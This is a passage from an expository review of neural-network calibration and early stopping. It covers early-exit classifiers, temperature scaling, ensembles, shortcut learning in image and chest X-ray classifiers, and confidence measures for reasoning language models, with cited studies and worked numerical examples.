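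The ideal rule in the table would stop at the first right label, but a real network can't do this without knowing the answer. The table also counts a picture as right if any exit labeled it correctly, and some of those labels may be lucky guesses. A confidence threshold recovers few of the spoiled labels. Their average confidence was about 0.3 when they were right, compared with 0.6 for other right labels, so the network ran most of these pictures past the exit that labeled them correctly.

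### How often each error occurs

VGG-16, one of the four networks, classified 24% of the Tiny ImageNet pictures correctly at its first exit and 59% at its final classifier. It got only 3% right at the first exit and wrong at the end, so it got 21% right at both. If it had always stopped at the first exit, it would have made anticipatory errors on the 38% that only the final classifier got right, and avoided the final classifier's errors on 3%.

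Stopping only when a threshold is met works better than stopping every time. When Kaya and colleagues set the threshold so that the network used at most half the computation on average, accuracy was 44.2%, compared with 58.6% for the full network. Early exits also correct some of the full network's errors, so at least 14% of all pictures must have been labelled wrongly by an early exit but correctly by the full network. With up to three-quarters of the computation, accuracy was 58.5%, so early exits introduced only slightly more errors than they corrected. The highest accuracy at any threshold was 60.4%.

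These figures are for exits that the researchers added to a finished network. When they trained the exits and the network together, accuracy at half the computation rose to 56.2%, and the best accuracy was 63.4%. Much of the early-exit networks' advantage over ordinary ones in this study therefore comes from this joint training, not from stopping early.

Some confident early errors aren't anticipatory. Bajpai and Hanawal tracked a language network's confidence as it classified sentences as positive or negative. They report that when an early layer gave high confidence to the wrong category, later layers rarely corrected it. A review saying that a film "would have been good" with a better climax may look positive because of the word "good". The network needs some way other than running more layers to detect such errors.

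### Better confidence at each exit

In *Fixing Overconfidence in Dynamic Neural Networks*, Meronen, Trapp and colleagues (2023) try to lower each exit's confidence when there is little basis for it. Training gives an exit one set of weights, although many similar sets would have fitted the training data almost as well. They use the Laplace approximation to represent this range as a bell-shaped distribution around the trained weights. For each picture, they draw 50 sets of scores from the distribution, convert each set to probabilities and average them. If half the draws give "snake" a probability of 95% and the other half 55%, the average is 75%.

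The network then averages the probabilities from all the exits it has reached, giving more weight to those that took more computation. Suppose the first exit gives "snake" 40% after one unit of computation, and the second gives it 85% after two. The combined confidence is (1 × 40% + 2 × 85%) / 3 = 70%, so a network with a 75% threshold keeps computing.

Neither step requires retraining. On CIFAR-100, accuracy at the second-to-last exit rose from 69.1% to 70.9%. The researchers also looked at pictures for which that exit gave the true category less than a 50% probability. The original network was overconfident on many of these, while the modified one was usually uncertain, as it must be for a stopping rule to let it continue computing.

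Mofakhami and colleagues change how the network uses its confidence scores without changing the scores themselves. Before deployment, they test every exit on held-out pictures and record the exit's accuracy at each level of confidence. If labels at exit 5 with 80% confidence were right only 60% of the time, the network treats a new label like this as 60% reliable. The engineer then sets a threshold for accuracy instead of confidence. With a target of 73% on CIFAR-100, an ordinary confidence threshold gave 72.7% accuracy using an average of 2.4 of the eight layers. The new rule gave 74.0% using an average of 3.0 layers, so part of the improvement came from running longer.

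In the same comparison, the Laplace approximation used the fewest layers but missed most of the accuracy targets. This test put it at a disadvantage, however, because Mofakhami and colleagues ran it with one draw instead of 50 and with untuned default settings. They acknowledge that their own rule depends on new pictures resembling the held-out ones, and that it may not help an underconfident network.

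### What calibration does not settle

Both remedies are based on the assumption that more accurate confidence leads to better decisions about when to stop. *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* argues that this is only partly true. If every exit gave the true probability of each category for every picture, all the exits would give the same answers, and an engineer could delete all but the first. Running a network past its first exit is worthwhile only if the exits differ, and ordinary calibration doesn't control how they differ.

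The paper defines the right moment to stop as the first exit whose prediction is correct, or any exit after which no later prediction would be correct. For each exit, the researchers trained a small separate network to predict whether it was the right moment to stop. This network takes as input the five highest probabilities at the current exit and the probabilities that earlier exits gave the same categories. The researchers compared this method with temperature scaling, a standard correction for overconfidence.

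| Network and photographs | Computation allowed | Accuracy, uncorrected | Accuracy, calibrated | Accuracy, trained to predict when to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSDNet, CIFAR-100 | 25% | 71.4% | 71.9% | 73.3% |
| MSDNet, CIFAR-100 | 50% | 75.0% | 75.3% | 75.7% |
| ViT-Small, ImageNet | 25% | 39.7% | 39.4% | 40.2% |
| ViT-Small, ImageNet | 50% | 71.0% | 72.0% | 72.5% |
| EfficientNet-B2, ImageNet | 25% | 34.0% | 33.7% | 34.5% |
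| EfficientNet-B2, ImageNet | 50% | 62.2% | 63.0% | 63.5% |

Calibration reduced the average calibration error of the exits from between 0.16 and 0.21 to 0.02, but accuracy rose by at most one percentage point and twice fell slightly. In another test, the researchers deliberately made a calibrated network overconfident, and its accuracy improved for the same amount of computation. They tried many thresholds and compared accuracy at equal amounts of computation, so the outcome depended on which pictures exited first, not on whether the network's confidence matched its accuracy. An engineer who sets a threshold of 90% and expects one error in ten still needs calibrated confidence.

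The new score also creates a risk in high-stakes uses. It is high when the label is probably right, but also when the network can't classify the case correctly even with more computation. A hospital that used the score to decide which cases a doctor should review would leave those errors unreviewed. The score is suitable for deciding when to stop computing, but the hospital needs a separate, calibrated confidence score to decide which cases to check.

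### Other sources of evidence

Jazbec, Allingham and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Anytime Classification in Early-Exit Architectures by Enforcing Conditional Monotonicity*, adjust a trained network so that the probability of the true category rarely falls from one exit to the next. They report that it falls at some exit in far fewer test cases than with the unmodified networks. Calibrating each exit separately also helped, but less. The method mainly keeps a network from replacing a correct label with a wrong one at a later exit. It does less to prevent a premature exit, since the true category's probability could climb steadily from 2% to 5% while a wrong category has 95%. The researchers point out that a network giving the true category zero probability at every exit would score perfectly on their measure.

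Bajpai and Hanawal add a second small classifier at each exit that scores how hard the case is. To train it, they average the probability that all the exits give to each training example's true category, and mark the examples with the lowest averages as hard. If a case's score is above one threshold (0.65 in their illustration), the network sends it to an expert, either a person or a larger model. Otherwise, the network gives a label if its confidence is above another threshold (0.90) and continues to the next layer if not. The network can therefore send a case to the expert even when it is confident in a wrong label, if the case resembles the training examples marked as hard.

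They report that this system, SPEED, halves the risk of a wrong label and runs 2.05 times as fast as the full network. How useful this is depends on how many cases SPEED hands to the expert, because withholding enough labels can lower the risk of almost any classifier. They also assume that the expert always gives the true label, but doctors and larger models both make mistakes.

*SQUAD* (Gambella, Pittorino and colleagues, 2026) uses agreement among three networks to decide when to stop. At each exit the networks vote, starting with the one that needs the least computation, until at least two choose the same category. The system then uses a t-test to calculate a cautious lower estimate of their average confidence, and stops if that estimate reaches a set threshold. Suppose the threshold is 95%. If two networks agree with confidences of 97% and 99%, the average is 98% but the lower estimate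 is about 92%, so all three continue to the next exit. If their confidences are 97.5% and 98%, the lower estimate is about 96%, so they stop.

This test rewards networks for having similar confidence, which isn't evidence that they are right. Three networks trained on the same pictures may share a mistake. Gambella and colleagues warn that voting would then reinforce it, especially at the first exits, so they search for network designs that tend to disagree.

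On CIFAR-100, the three networks were right 82.2% of the time, compared with 79.3% for a single early-exit network with about the same delay. Together they needed 879 million operations per picture, compared with 312 million for the single network, so the method saves time only if the three can run in parallel. The single network also came from a different family of designs, so voting may not account for the whole gain. The calibration error was 0.8% for pictures that left at the first exit but 21.5% for those that reached the last one, which receives the hardest pictures and has to label them all.

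### Certified limits for language models that reason

Unlike these remedies, the procedure by Ringel and colleagues guarantees a limit on the errors that stopping early causes. Dong, Qin and Shah (2026), in *When Does Learning to Stop Help?*, apply the same kind of test to language models that write out their reasoning before answering. Each word or part of a word takes computation, so services try to cut the reasoning short. The paper's test limits the accuracy gap between the early answer and the answer after full reasoning.

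In one of the researchers' examples, Darrell's and Allen's ages are in the ratio 7 to 11 and add up to 162, and the model has to give Allen's age in ten years. Its reasoning takes 1,060 tokens (words or pieces of words), and they asked it for a provisional answer at seven points.

| Tokens of reasoning | 0 | 128 | 256 | 384 | 512 | 768 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provisional answer | 99 | 99 | 112 | 119 | 109 | 109 | 109 |

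The right answer is 109. The model could have stopped at 512 tokens and used half the computation, but a rule of stopping after two matching answers in a row would have ended the run at 128 tokens, with the wrong answer.

Dong and colleagues compared two policies for stopping a model's reasoning early. Under a fixed budget, the model stops after the same number of tokens on every question. Under a learned rule, the model gives provisional answers at up to 14 points and stops when a small classifier predicts that stopping is safe. The classifier uses the model's confidence, how long the answer has stayed the same, how much reasoning the model has done, and how often words such as "wait" appear. The researchers tested each policy on calibration questions and accepted only settings that kept the accuracy gap below 5%, with 95% certainty.

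Across 15 combinations of model and task, the learned rule saved an average of 22.7% of the tokens and the fixed budget 20.5%. With Qwen3-32B, the learned rule saved far more than the fixed budget on school arithmetic (50.6% against 33.6%) but far less on multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects (19.2% against 33.4%). The model got many of those multiple-choice questions wrong even with full reasoning, so stopping early on them couldn't lower its accuracy. A fixed budget shortens every long attempt, with no need to detect which ones will fail.

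Rules based on a single signal did worse. The researchers certified four of them together (confidence, uncertainty, a jump in confidence, and repeated answers), and these saved less than the fixed budget in 13 of the 15 combinations. A signal that sometimes indicates high confidence in a wrong answer can meet a 5% limit only with a very strict threshold, which seldom stops the model early. Overconfidence can therefore eliminate most of the saving expected from early stopping.

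The better policy also depends on how much error is acceptable. In 8 of the 15 combinations, the policies' ranking changed at least once as the error limit rose from 5% to 20%. Frequent checks can also cost more than they save if a service has to pay to resend the earlier reasoning for each provisional answer.

The guarantee doesn't carry over to a different kind of question. When the researchers calibrated a policy on one task and used it on another, the gap exceeded 5% in 18 of 44 pairings for both the fixed budget and the learned rule. A budget set on school arithmetic lost 22.6% of harder mathematics problems with one model, and the largest loss in any pairing was 50.8%. Recalibrating on the new task brought the average gap below the limit in every pairing. Recalibration requires at least 59 questions with known answers, even if early stopping loses none of them.

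### A network that responds like people

People also become less accurate when they answer faster. In *The neural network RTNet exhibits the signatures of human perceptual decision-making*, Rafiei, Shekhar and Rahnev (2024) built a network to imitate this. RTNet processes the same picture repeatedly with slightly different, randomly drawn weights, adds up the evidence for each category, and answers when one total reaches a threshold. This makes it closer to Wald's test than to an early-exit network, which can stop at an early layer. Lowering the threshold makes RTNet faster and less accurate.

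The researchers compared RTNet with 60 people who identified handwritten digits obscured by noise. For individual pictures that RTNet hadn't seen before, its accuracy, response time and confidence correlated positively with those of the participants.

Such a correlation makes RTNet useful for predicting human responses, but it does not show that the network and people use the same mechanism, because different mechanisms can produce the same pattern of times and errors. It also does not show that the network's confidence is calibrated. If people are overconfident on a certain kind of picture, a network that closely matches their responses will be overconfident on it too.

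## Experiments on shortcut features and unfamiliar inputs

Researchers have to change the input to find shortcut errors, which waiting longer does not correct. Ordinary test cases seldom reveal these errors because the shortcut feature usually predicts the category as well in those cases as it did in training.

### Ways to expose a shortcut

A researcher can build inputs in which two features indicate different categories, as in the star and moon experiment, and see which one determines the label. The researcher can also remove one feature, or copy it from one input to another, without changing the rest. If pasting a hospital's mark onto a healthy patient's X-ray changes the label to "pneumonia", the mark may well be the reason. But any unnatural edit can change a classifier's output, so the researcher also has to paste in irrelevant patches of the same size and compare the effects.

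Testing the classifier at a new site doesn't require editing the inputs, and it shows how much accuracy the classifier loses there, but it is weaker evidence about the cause. Accuracy may fall because patients at the new hospital are less ill or because its doctors define the disease differently. It may also stay high because the same shortcut works at both hospitals.

### A cat with the skin of an elephant

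*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested whether image networks recognize objects mainly by shape, as many researchers believed. The experiments used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface pattern of another, to create images whose shape and texture conflicted, such as a cat with an elephant's skin.

The experiment combined 160 photographs of objects with 48 pictures of textures, in 16 categories such as cat, elephant, bottle and truck, to make 1,280 pictures with conflicting shape and texture cues. All four networks in the study had classified the original pictures correctly, so if a network ignored a cat's shape in a combined picture, the reason was not that it had failed to recognize the original cat. People saw each picture for 300 milliseconds, followed by a burst of visual noise meant to limit further processing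 in the brain, and then chose one of the 16 categories. The instructions told them that there was no right or wrong answer.

| | Chose the shape | Chose the texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

These shares leave out answers that matched neither cue. Such answers were common for both people and networks because some pictures were hard to recognize.

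In one example, ResNet-50 labeled an ordinary photograph of a cat "tabby cat" with 71.1% confidence. It labeled the cat with elephant skin "Indian elephant" with 63.9% confidence, and its next two guesses were a lemur and a black swan. A system that released labels above a 60% confidence threshold would have released both.

The researchers had also tried silhouettes and line drawings, which lowered the networks' accuracy much more than people's. But the networks had not been trained on such pictures, so unfamiliarity could explain those failures. The repainted pictures look more like photographs, which reduces this problem. Some of it remains because no training photograph shows a cat with elephant skin.

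Geirhos and colleagues tested whether the preference for texture came from the network or its training data by repainting every training photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the category. To check this, they trained a network that could only use patches of 9 by 9 pixels. The right category was among its top five guesses 70% of the time on ordinary photographs, but only 10% of the time on the repainted ones. When they trained ResNet-50 on the repainted photographs, the share of its decisions that followed shape rose from 22% to 81%. The same design can therefore learn shape if texture is no longer an easy way to lower the loss.

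| Training photographs for ResNet-50 | Accuracy on ordinary photographs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1% |
| Repainted | 60.2% |
| Both | 74.6% |
| Both, then ordinary again | 76.7% |

The network with the 81% preference for shape lost 16 percentage points of accuracy on ordinary photographs. But it handled almost every distortion the researchers tried, such as noise and changes in contrast, better than the original network did. Blur was an exception. Adding ordinary photographs to the training recovered the lost accuracy.

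Whether texture counts as a "shortcut" depends on how the classifier is used. Real elephants have elephant skin, so a classifier of holiday photographs could rely on skin texture for years without much harm.

### Letters on an X-ray

Many of the classifiers that researchers built in 2020 to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays were trained on positive cases from one source and negative cases from another, so any difference between the sources separated the two categories perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained some in the same way and examined what the classifiers had learned.

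Their first dataset combined 408 positive X-rays from an online collection, mostly cropped from figures in scientific papers, with about 112,000 negative ones from a single American hospital. The second combined 1,596 positive X-rays from several hospitals around Valencia in Spain with about 96,000 negative ones from one hospital in the same region. They later excluded some types of image from both datasets. A classifier trained on the first dataset did well on new X-rays from the same sources, but lost half its predictive performance on the Spanish ones.

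Classifiers trained on the Spanish data also did well on X-rays from the same sources but badly on the other dataset. The researchers had expected the Spanish data to contain fewer shortcuts because both categories came from one region.

The researchers checked other possible reasons for the drop. Simpler classifiers lost as much performance, so the network's size did not explain it. The Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, so some patients labeled as infected might have had normal lungs, making their infection impossible to detect on an X-ray. But the drop persisted when they counted only the patients in whom a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19.

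X-rays usually carry a letter or token that marks the patient's left or right side, and its style differed between the sources. The researchers then swapped these markers between an X-ray of a patient with COVID-19 and one of a patient without it. The classifier's odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of about 280 for the first patient and rose by a factor of about a million for the second. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the first patient's odds as much as the marker did, and only about four raised the second patient's odds as much.

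In the positive X-rays, the shoulders tended to appear at the top edge of the picture. When the researchers moved the shoulders to the top corners in an X-ray of a patient without COVID-19, the classifier's predicted odds of the disease rose by a factor of about 700. These experiments show that irrelevant features could greatly change the classifier's output, though the factors come from individual images and don't describe the average X-ray.

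The classifiers had probably learned some real signs of disease too. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that most influence the output, sometimes highlighted the lungs. The researchers also trained another network to make negative X-rays look positive. It clouded the lungs, as COVID-19 does, but often also changed the markers and the edges of the picture. The classifiers gave most of the altered X-rays the opposite label.

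Even the performance that remained at the new hospitals might have come partly from shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues showed that networks could recognize a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam had entered from the front or the back, in both datasets. If either feature is correlated with COVID-19 in both datasets, a classifier can use it and still pass a test at a new site. The researchers conclude that only a minority of the performance came from real signs of the disease. They inferred this from the size of the drop and the existence of shared shortcuts, but did not measure the share directly.

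The researchers examined reconstructions of published classifiers, because other teams had usually released instructions instead of the trained networks. Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* reports that the final study covered hundreds of variants. Janizek told the magazine that the network's design had a limited effect and better data a sizable one.

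### What happens at a new site

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018) describes the pneumonia classifier that learned to identify hospitals. The paper measures performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a classifier scores a random ill patient higher than a random healthy one. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking.

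| Source of the training X-rays | AUC at the same source | AUC at new sites |
|---|---|---|
| National Institutes of Health (NIH) | 0.750 | 0.695 (Mount Sinai), 0.725 (Indiana) |
| Mount Sinai Hospital | 0.802 | 0.717 (NIH), 0.756 (Indiana) |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.815 (Indiana) |

The drop was statistically significant in three of the five comparisons. Pneumonia was much more common at one hospital than at the other, so the 0.931 in the last row isn't good evidence that more varied data helped. Ranking patients only by their hospital's base rate, without using the X-rays, would have given an AUC of 0.861. Tested within each hospital, the jointly trained classifier had an AUC of 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH, about the same as classifiers trained on one hospital alone.

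Calibration also varied widely between sites. A calibration slope compares differences in predicted risk with differences in how often patients are actually ill, and the ideal value is 1. A classifier trained at Mount Sinai had the lowest slope in the study, 0.047, so its predicted risks differed far more between patients than their actual risks did.

Classifiers do not always perform much worse on data from new sources. *Multicenter Clinical Validation of an Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Classification Model* (2026) tested a classifier that sorts images of the throat into low and high risk. It was right 90% of the time on data from its original source, 85% in Greece and 88% in Spain, and neither drop was statistically significant. By contrast, *Cross-Dataset Generalization in Phonocardiogram Murmur Classification* (2026) includes two simple classifiers of heart sounds whose AUCs fell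 from 0.67 and 0.69 to 0.31 and 0.32 on outside recordings, below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

Accuracy dropped even more in wildlife recognition. *Deep learning in biology faces a transferability crisis* (O'Shea-Wheller and Murray, 2026), an opinion article in *PLOS Biology*, uses as its main example a network trained on more than 3 million pictures from automatic cameras in 18 American studies. The network identified animals correctly about 97% of the time in pictures like those it had trained on, but its accuracy fell to as low as about 36% on other collections from the same region.

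O'Shea-Wheller and Murray argue that no test set can cover every combination of distance, angle, background and species that a camera might record. They also cite medical studies in which good test results were a poor guide to other kinds of reliability. In skin and brain imaging, a network's initial accuracy did not predict how well it withstood deliberately misleading inputs. Across six collections of medical images, better performance on unfamiliar data did not make it easier to detect the network's mistakes on familiar data.

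They recommend that researchers publish their test images and state the conditions under which the accuracy should hold. They also want more researchers to offer online previews, so that users can try a classifier on their own labelled pictures before relying on it. They write that testing on data from the intended use is the only true evaluation for now.

The article's broadest claim is that most current measures of how well classifiers transfer are severely misleading outside tightly constrained tasks. A few cases can't establish that, and the throat classifier is a counterexample, though its task may be tightly constrained. The 36% figure is also a worst case, and the article doesn't separate shortcuts such as background from other causes such as unfamiliar species. It also doesn't report the network's confidence, so it doesn't show whether users would have had any warning.

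### Overconfidence and temperature scaling

Guo and colleagues found that networks could be overconfident even on test pictures that resembled the training data. In most of their tests, the expected calibration error was between 4% and 10%. On CIFAR-100, it was 4.9% for an old 5-layer network and 16.5% for a 110-layer one.

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* varied one part of the design at a time and found that calibration error grew with the number of layers and the number of features in each layer, and when the penalty on large weights was reduced. The paper does not claim to know the cause, but one training run illustrates a likely mechanism. Late in training, errors on the test pictures fell from 29% to 27% while the log loss rose. The network's labels became more accurate as its probabilities got worse, which the theory of scores that grow without limit would suggest.

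Their preferred correction was temperature scaling, which divides all the scores by one number, $T$, before softmax turns them into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The engineer runs the finished network on labelled pictures it did not train on and chooses the $T$ that gives the lowest log loss. In the farmyard example, the scores were 3 for cow, 1 for horse and 0 for sheep. Dividing them by a temperature of 2 gives 1.5, 0.5 and 0.

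| | Cow | Horse | Sheep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability at $T = 1$ | 84.4% | 11.4% | 4.2% |
| Probability at $T = 2$ | 62.9% | 23.1% | 14.0% |

Dividing every score by the same positive number can't change their order, so cow still comes first, horse second and sheep third. The correction therefore changes neither the labels nor the accuracy. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) proves that any other correction that uses only weighted sums of the scores changes the label for some inputs.

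Temperature scaling reduced the calibration error of the 110-layer network from 16.5% to 1.3%. A more flexible correction, with a separate weight for every pair of categories, raised the error to 25.5% because it had too many weights to learn from the 5,000 held-out pictures.

A single fitted number can also be wrong if the held-out set is too small. Suppose the set has only 20 pictures and the network happens to label all of them correctly. The log loss then falls as the temperature approaches zero, so the procedure pushes every confidence towards 100%. Mattei and Loureiro suggest not allowing temperatures below 1, which prevents the correction from making the network more confident than it was.

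Temperature scaling can't correct a classifier's reliance on a shortcut. In the earlier example of a classifier that relied on the background, a cow on sand received the label "horse" with 98.9% confidence, while ordinary photographs received the correct label with 99%. A temperature of 2 would lower these figures to 90.5% and 90.9%, but the cow would still be labeled "horse", with almost the same confidence as the correct labels. If the held-out photographs used to fit the temperature also show every cow on grass, the classifier makes no mistakes on them, so the fitting wouldn't lower its confidence.

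Adding unusual photographs to the held-out set calibrates the classifier only on average. Suppose 80 of 100 held-out photographs have the usual background and 20 have the reverse, and the classifier gets the first group right and the second wrong. The best temperature makes its confidence about 80% for every photograph, which matches its accuracy over the whole set, but no confidence threshold can separate the right labels from the wrong ones. An engineer would have to change the training data, as Geirhos and colleagues did by repainting the photographs.

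### Calibration when the pictures change

A temperature suited to one set of pictures may not suit another. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested several methods on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet photographs with 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, each at five levels of severity. Ideally, a network's confidence would fall by as much as its accuracy.

With temperature scaling, calibration error was low on the original and slightly distorted photographs but increased significantly as the distortion grew. Temperature scaling still did better than no correction on these photographs. In a smaller test on rotated or shifted handwritten digits, nearly all the other methods outperformed it on the Brier score once the digits had changed enough.

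Ensembles held up better. An ensemble averages the probabilities from several networks, each trained separately on the same data from a different random start. Suppose five networks give a blurred picture a probability of "cat" of 95%, 90%, 60%, 20% and 15%. The first network alone would give 95%, but the ensemble gives 56%. On a clear picture of a cat, most of the networks would give high probabilities, so the average would stay high.

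Ovadia and colleagues found that ensembles of ten networks had the highest accuracy on distorted photographs and the lowest calibration error when the distortion was severe. Most of the benefit came from the first five networks. Single networks with twice as many filters (the pattern detectors in each layer) did not show the same improvement, so extra size alone doesn't explain the ensembles' advantage.

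Running five networks takes about five times the computation of running one, which is a serious drawback for a classifier that has to be fast. Averaging also helps only where the networks disagree. Blur affects different networks in different ways, but five networks trained on pictures of cows that always stand on grass may all learn the same shortcut. The distortion tests don't cover this case, because blurring a picture weakens the evidence without adding a feature that points to another category.

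### Newer networks

Several later designs were better calibrated than those Guo and colleagues had tested. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) compared 180 image networks from 16 families. Two of the best-calibrated families, Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer, don't use convolution, the standard technique of scanning a picture for small local patterns. These two were also more accurate than the older networks, so higher accuracy doesn't have to come with worse calibration.

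More training data did not account for the difference. In one family, increasing the number of pictures in the first stage of training from 1.3 million to 300 million left one network's calibration error after temperature scaling unchanged at 1.85%. Within most families, larger networks had slightly higher calibration error on familiar pictures but lower error on changed ones. Minderer and colleagues suspect that network design matters most, though they don't identify which part of it is responsible.

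Distortion still made these networks less accurate and less well calibrated, but their calibration declined more slowly than that of other families. The networks that were best calibrated on familiar pictures also tended to be best calibrated on several sets of unfamiliar ones. Choosing a better design therefore reduces overconfidence under distribution shift but doesn't eliminate it. The study didn't test whether those networks relied less on shortcuts.

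Evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mixed on whether current classifiers are overconfident. Mattei and Loureiro still describe modern deep classifiers as often overconfident, but they rely on earlier studies, including the one by Minderer and colleagues, in which the newest networks tested were well calibrated. Researchers are still working on the problem. *Calibration in One Go* (2026) is about training networks to be accurate and calibrated at the same time. Skoltech (2025), a Russian research university, announced a method in which experts state how sure they are of each training label, so that a network can learn to be less confident about ambiguous cases. The announcement gives no figures.

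Some recent measurements show large errors, such as those for the uncorrected early-exit networks in the 2025 comparison. One of these networks was a small Vision Transformer, but adding exits changes a network, so its results don't show how an ordinary Vision Transformer would perform.

The evidence on vision-language classifiers, which match pictures to written category names, is even less clear. In 2021, Minderer and colleagues found that one of them, CLIP, was well calibrated on general photographs for its level of accuracy, although it had not been trained on the test's categories in the usual way. An engineer who wants to use a newer model on X-rays would have to measure its calibration on them.

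### Inputs that belong to no category

Besides distorted pictures that still fit one of its categories, a classifier in use may receive inputs that fit none of them, such as a photograph of a foot sent to a classifier of chest X-rays. Any label would be wrong, so the program needs to detect that the input is unfamiliar and give no label.

The simplest way to detect unfamiliar inputs is to look for low confidence in the classifier's output. Ovadia and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits and then gave them pictures of letters. Most methods labeled the letters with high confidence, much as theory predicts for inputs far from the training data. But when networks trained on photographs of animals and vehicles received pictures of house numbers, temperature scaling spread the probabilities most evenly among the categories, even though its performance had deteriorated on distorted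 pictures. Ensembles also had fairly low confidence on the house numbers, and they were more accurate than most methods when their confidence was high.

*Trust Issues* (2020) reports that uncertainty estimates do not reliably detect unfamiliar cases in tables of medical data.

Other methods add a separate detector or train the classifier with an extra category for "none of these". Ovadia and colleagues left these methods out of the comparison because some need examples of unfamiliar inputs in advance, which makes a fair test difficult. For example, a detector trained to reject photographs of feet may not reject a child's X-ray when the classifier is meant for adults' X-rays.

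Detecting unfamiliar inputs also does little to prevent many shortcut errors. The chest X-ray and the transplanted marker were each ordinary, and only their combination was misleading. A detector might flag every picture from a new hospital, but the system would then withhold correct labels as well as wrong ones.

### How often shortcuts cause errors in use

An experiment with conflicting cues measures how often a classifier follows the shortcut when the cues disagree. The number of errors it makes in practice also depends on how often such conflicts occur. ResNet-50 followed texture in 78% of its decisions about the repainted pictures, but if one picture in 1,000 had such a conflict, texture would mislead the network on fewer than one in 1,000. A COVID-19 classifier, however, could miss many of a hospital's infected patients if the hospital put the marker typical of the negative training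 cases on every X-ray.

The choice of data also affects how often researchers find shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts in COVID-19 chest x-ray data sets* describes programs that test whether an irrelevant property, such as sharpness or contrast, separates positive X-rays from negative ones. The programs detected both shortcuts in a popular dataset that computer scientists had assembled, but neither in three datasets that medical professionals had curated. One of the three was the Valencia collection, which supplied DeGrave and colleagues with positive cases. A clean collection can therefore become part of a misleading dataset when someone adds negative cases from another source. The programs test only for shortcuts that their designers thought of.

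Classifiers with obvious shortcuts may never reach patients. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* cites a review, done a year after the pandemic began, that found a lack of clinically usable imaging models, and names shortcut learning as a major reason. Faulty classifiers that stay in the laboratory cause no misdiagnoses, so counting them would overstate the problem in hospitals. But a classifier whose shortcut works at every test site could pass the usual checks and enter use without anyone noticing the shortcut. To estimate how often that happens, researchers need records of the labels that classifiers gave in use and of what later proved to be true.

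## Experiments on language models used as classifiers

A language model can classify inputs without any training for that task. The model predicts the next token, so an engineer can put the input and a list of categories in a prompt and ask which category fits. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers can use that text to find out when a model chose its label. But a language model has no single output that serves as its confidence, and different ways of measuring confidence can give very different numbers.

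### Three ways to read a confidence

Suppose an engineer gives a language model an email and asks whether it is spam. The model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. "Yes" might get 30%, "yes" 12%, "No" 5% and "no" 3%, while other openings, such as "This", share the remaining 50%. The engineer adds up the wordings of each answer and ignores everything else, so the confidence in "spam" is 42/(42 + 8), or 84%. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, use the same calculation for any fixed set of answers:

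$$P(a) = \frac{\sum_{y \in \Sigma(a)} p(y \mid x)}{\sum_{b} \sum_{y \in \Sigma(b)} p(y \mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is the text so far and $\Sigma(a)$ is the list of wordings that count as answer $a$. The result depends on which wordings are listed. If 10 of the remaining 50 percentage points belong to "Probably not" and the engineer adds it to the wordings for "no", the confidence drops to 42/60, or 70%, even though the model hasn't changed.

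Another way to estimate confidence is to run the model several times on the same prompt. Models usually choose each token partly at random, so the reasoning and the label can differ between runs. If 7 of 10 runs end in "spam", the confidence is 70%. This takes ten times the computation of a single run.

The engineer can also ask the model for a confidence estimate. The model produces an estimate such as "90%" the same way it produces any other text, so the number may not match either its token probabilities or its accuracy.

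### Cutting the reasoning short

To find out when a model settled on its label, researchers let it finish, cut its written reasoning at several points, and make it answer immediately from each shortened version. Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026) cut the reasoning in 10% steps from 0% to 100% in *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*. They sampled several answers at each cut and recorded how many agreed with the model's final answer. Two invented examples, with fewer cuts, show the patterns they looked for.

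| Share of the reasoning kept | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, gradual | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 90% | 100% |
| Agreement, settled early | 90% | 100% | 90% | 100% | 90% | 100% |

Gai and colleagues summarize each row with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if agreement rises at every step and near 0 if it has no trend. The correlation is 1 for the first row and 0.29 for the second. They count anything below 0.4 as premature commitment, which they call "premature confidence".

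Rank correlation depends only on the order of the numbers, so a model whose agreement rose steadily from 95% to 100% would count as gradual even though its answer was almost settled at the start. Agreement also doesn't measure accuracy, so the answers in both rows could be wrong.

### Early answers and flawed reasoning

Gai and colleagues probed two 32-billion-parameter models on four sets of questions. A third model, o3-mini, then split the models' reasoning into statements and checked each one against the question and the earlier statements.

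| Questions | Flaws per answer, settled early | Flaws per answer, gradual | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSQA (common sense) | 0.47 | 0.17 | 2.8 |
| LSAT (legal reasoning) | 5.84 | 4.36 | 1.3 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 2.78 | 2.50 | 1.1 |
| MuSR (multi-step problems) | 1.14 | 1.05 | 1.1 |

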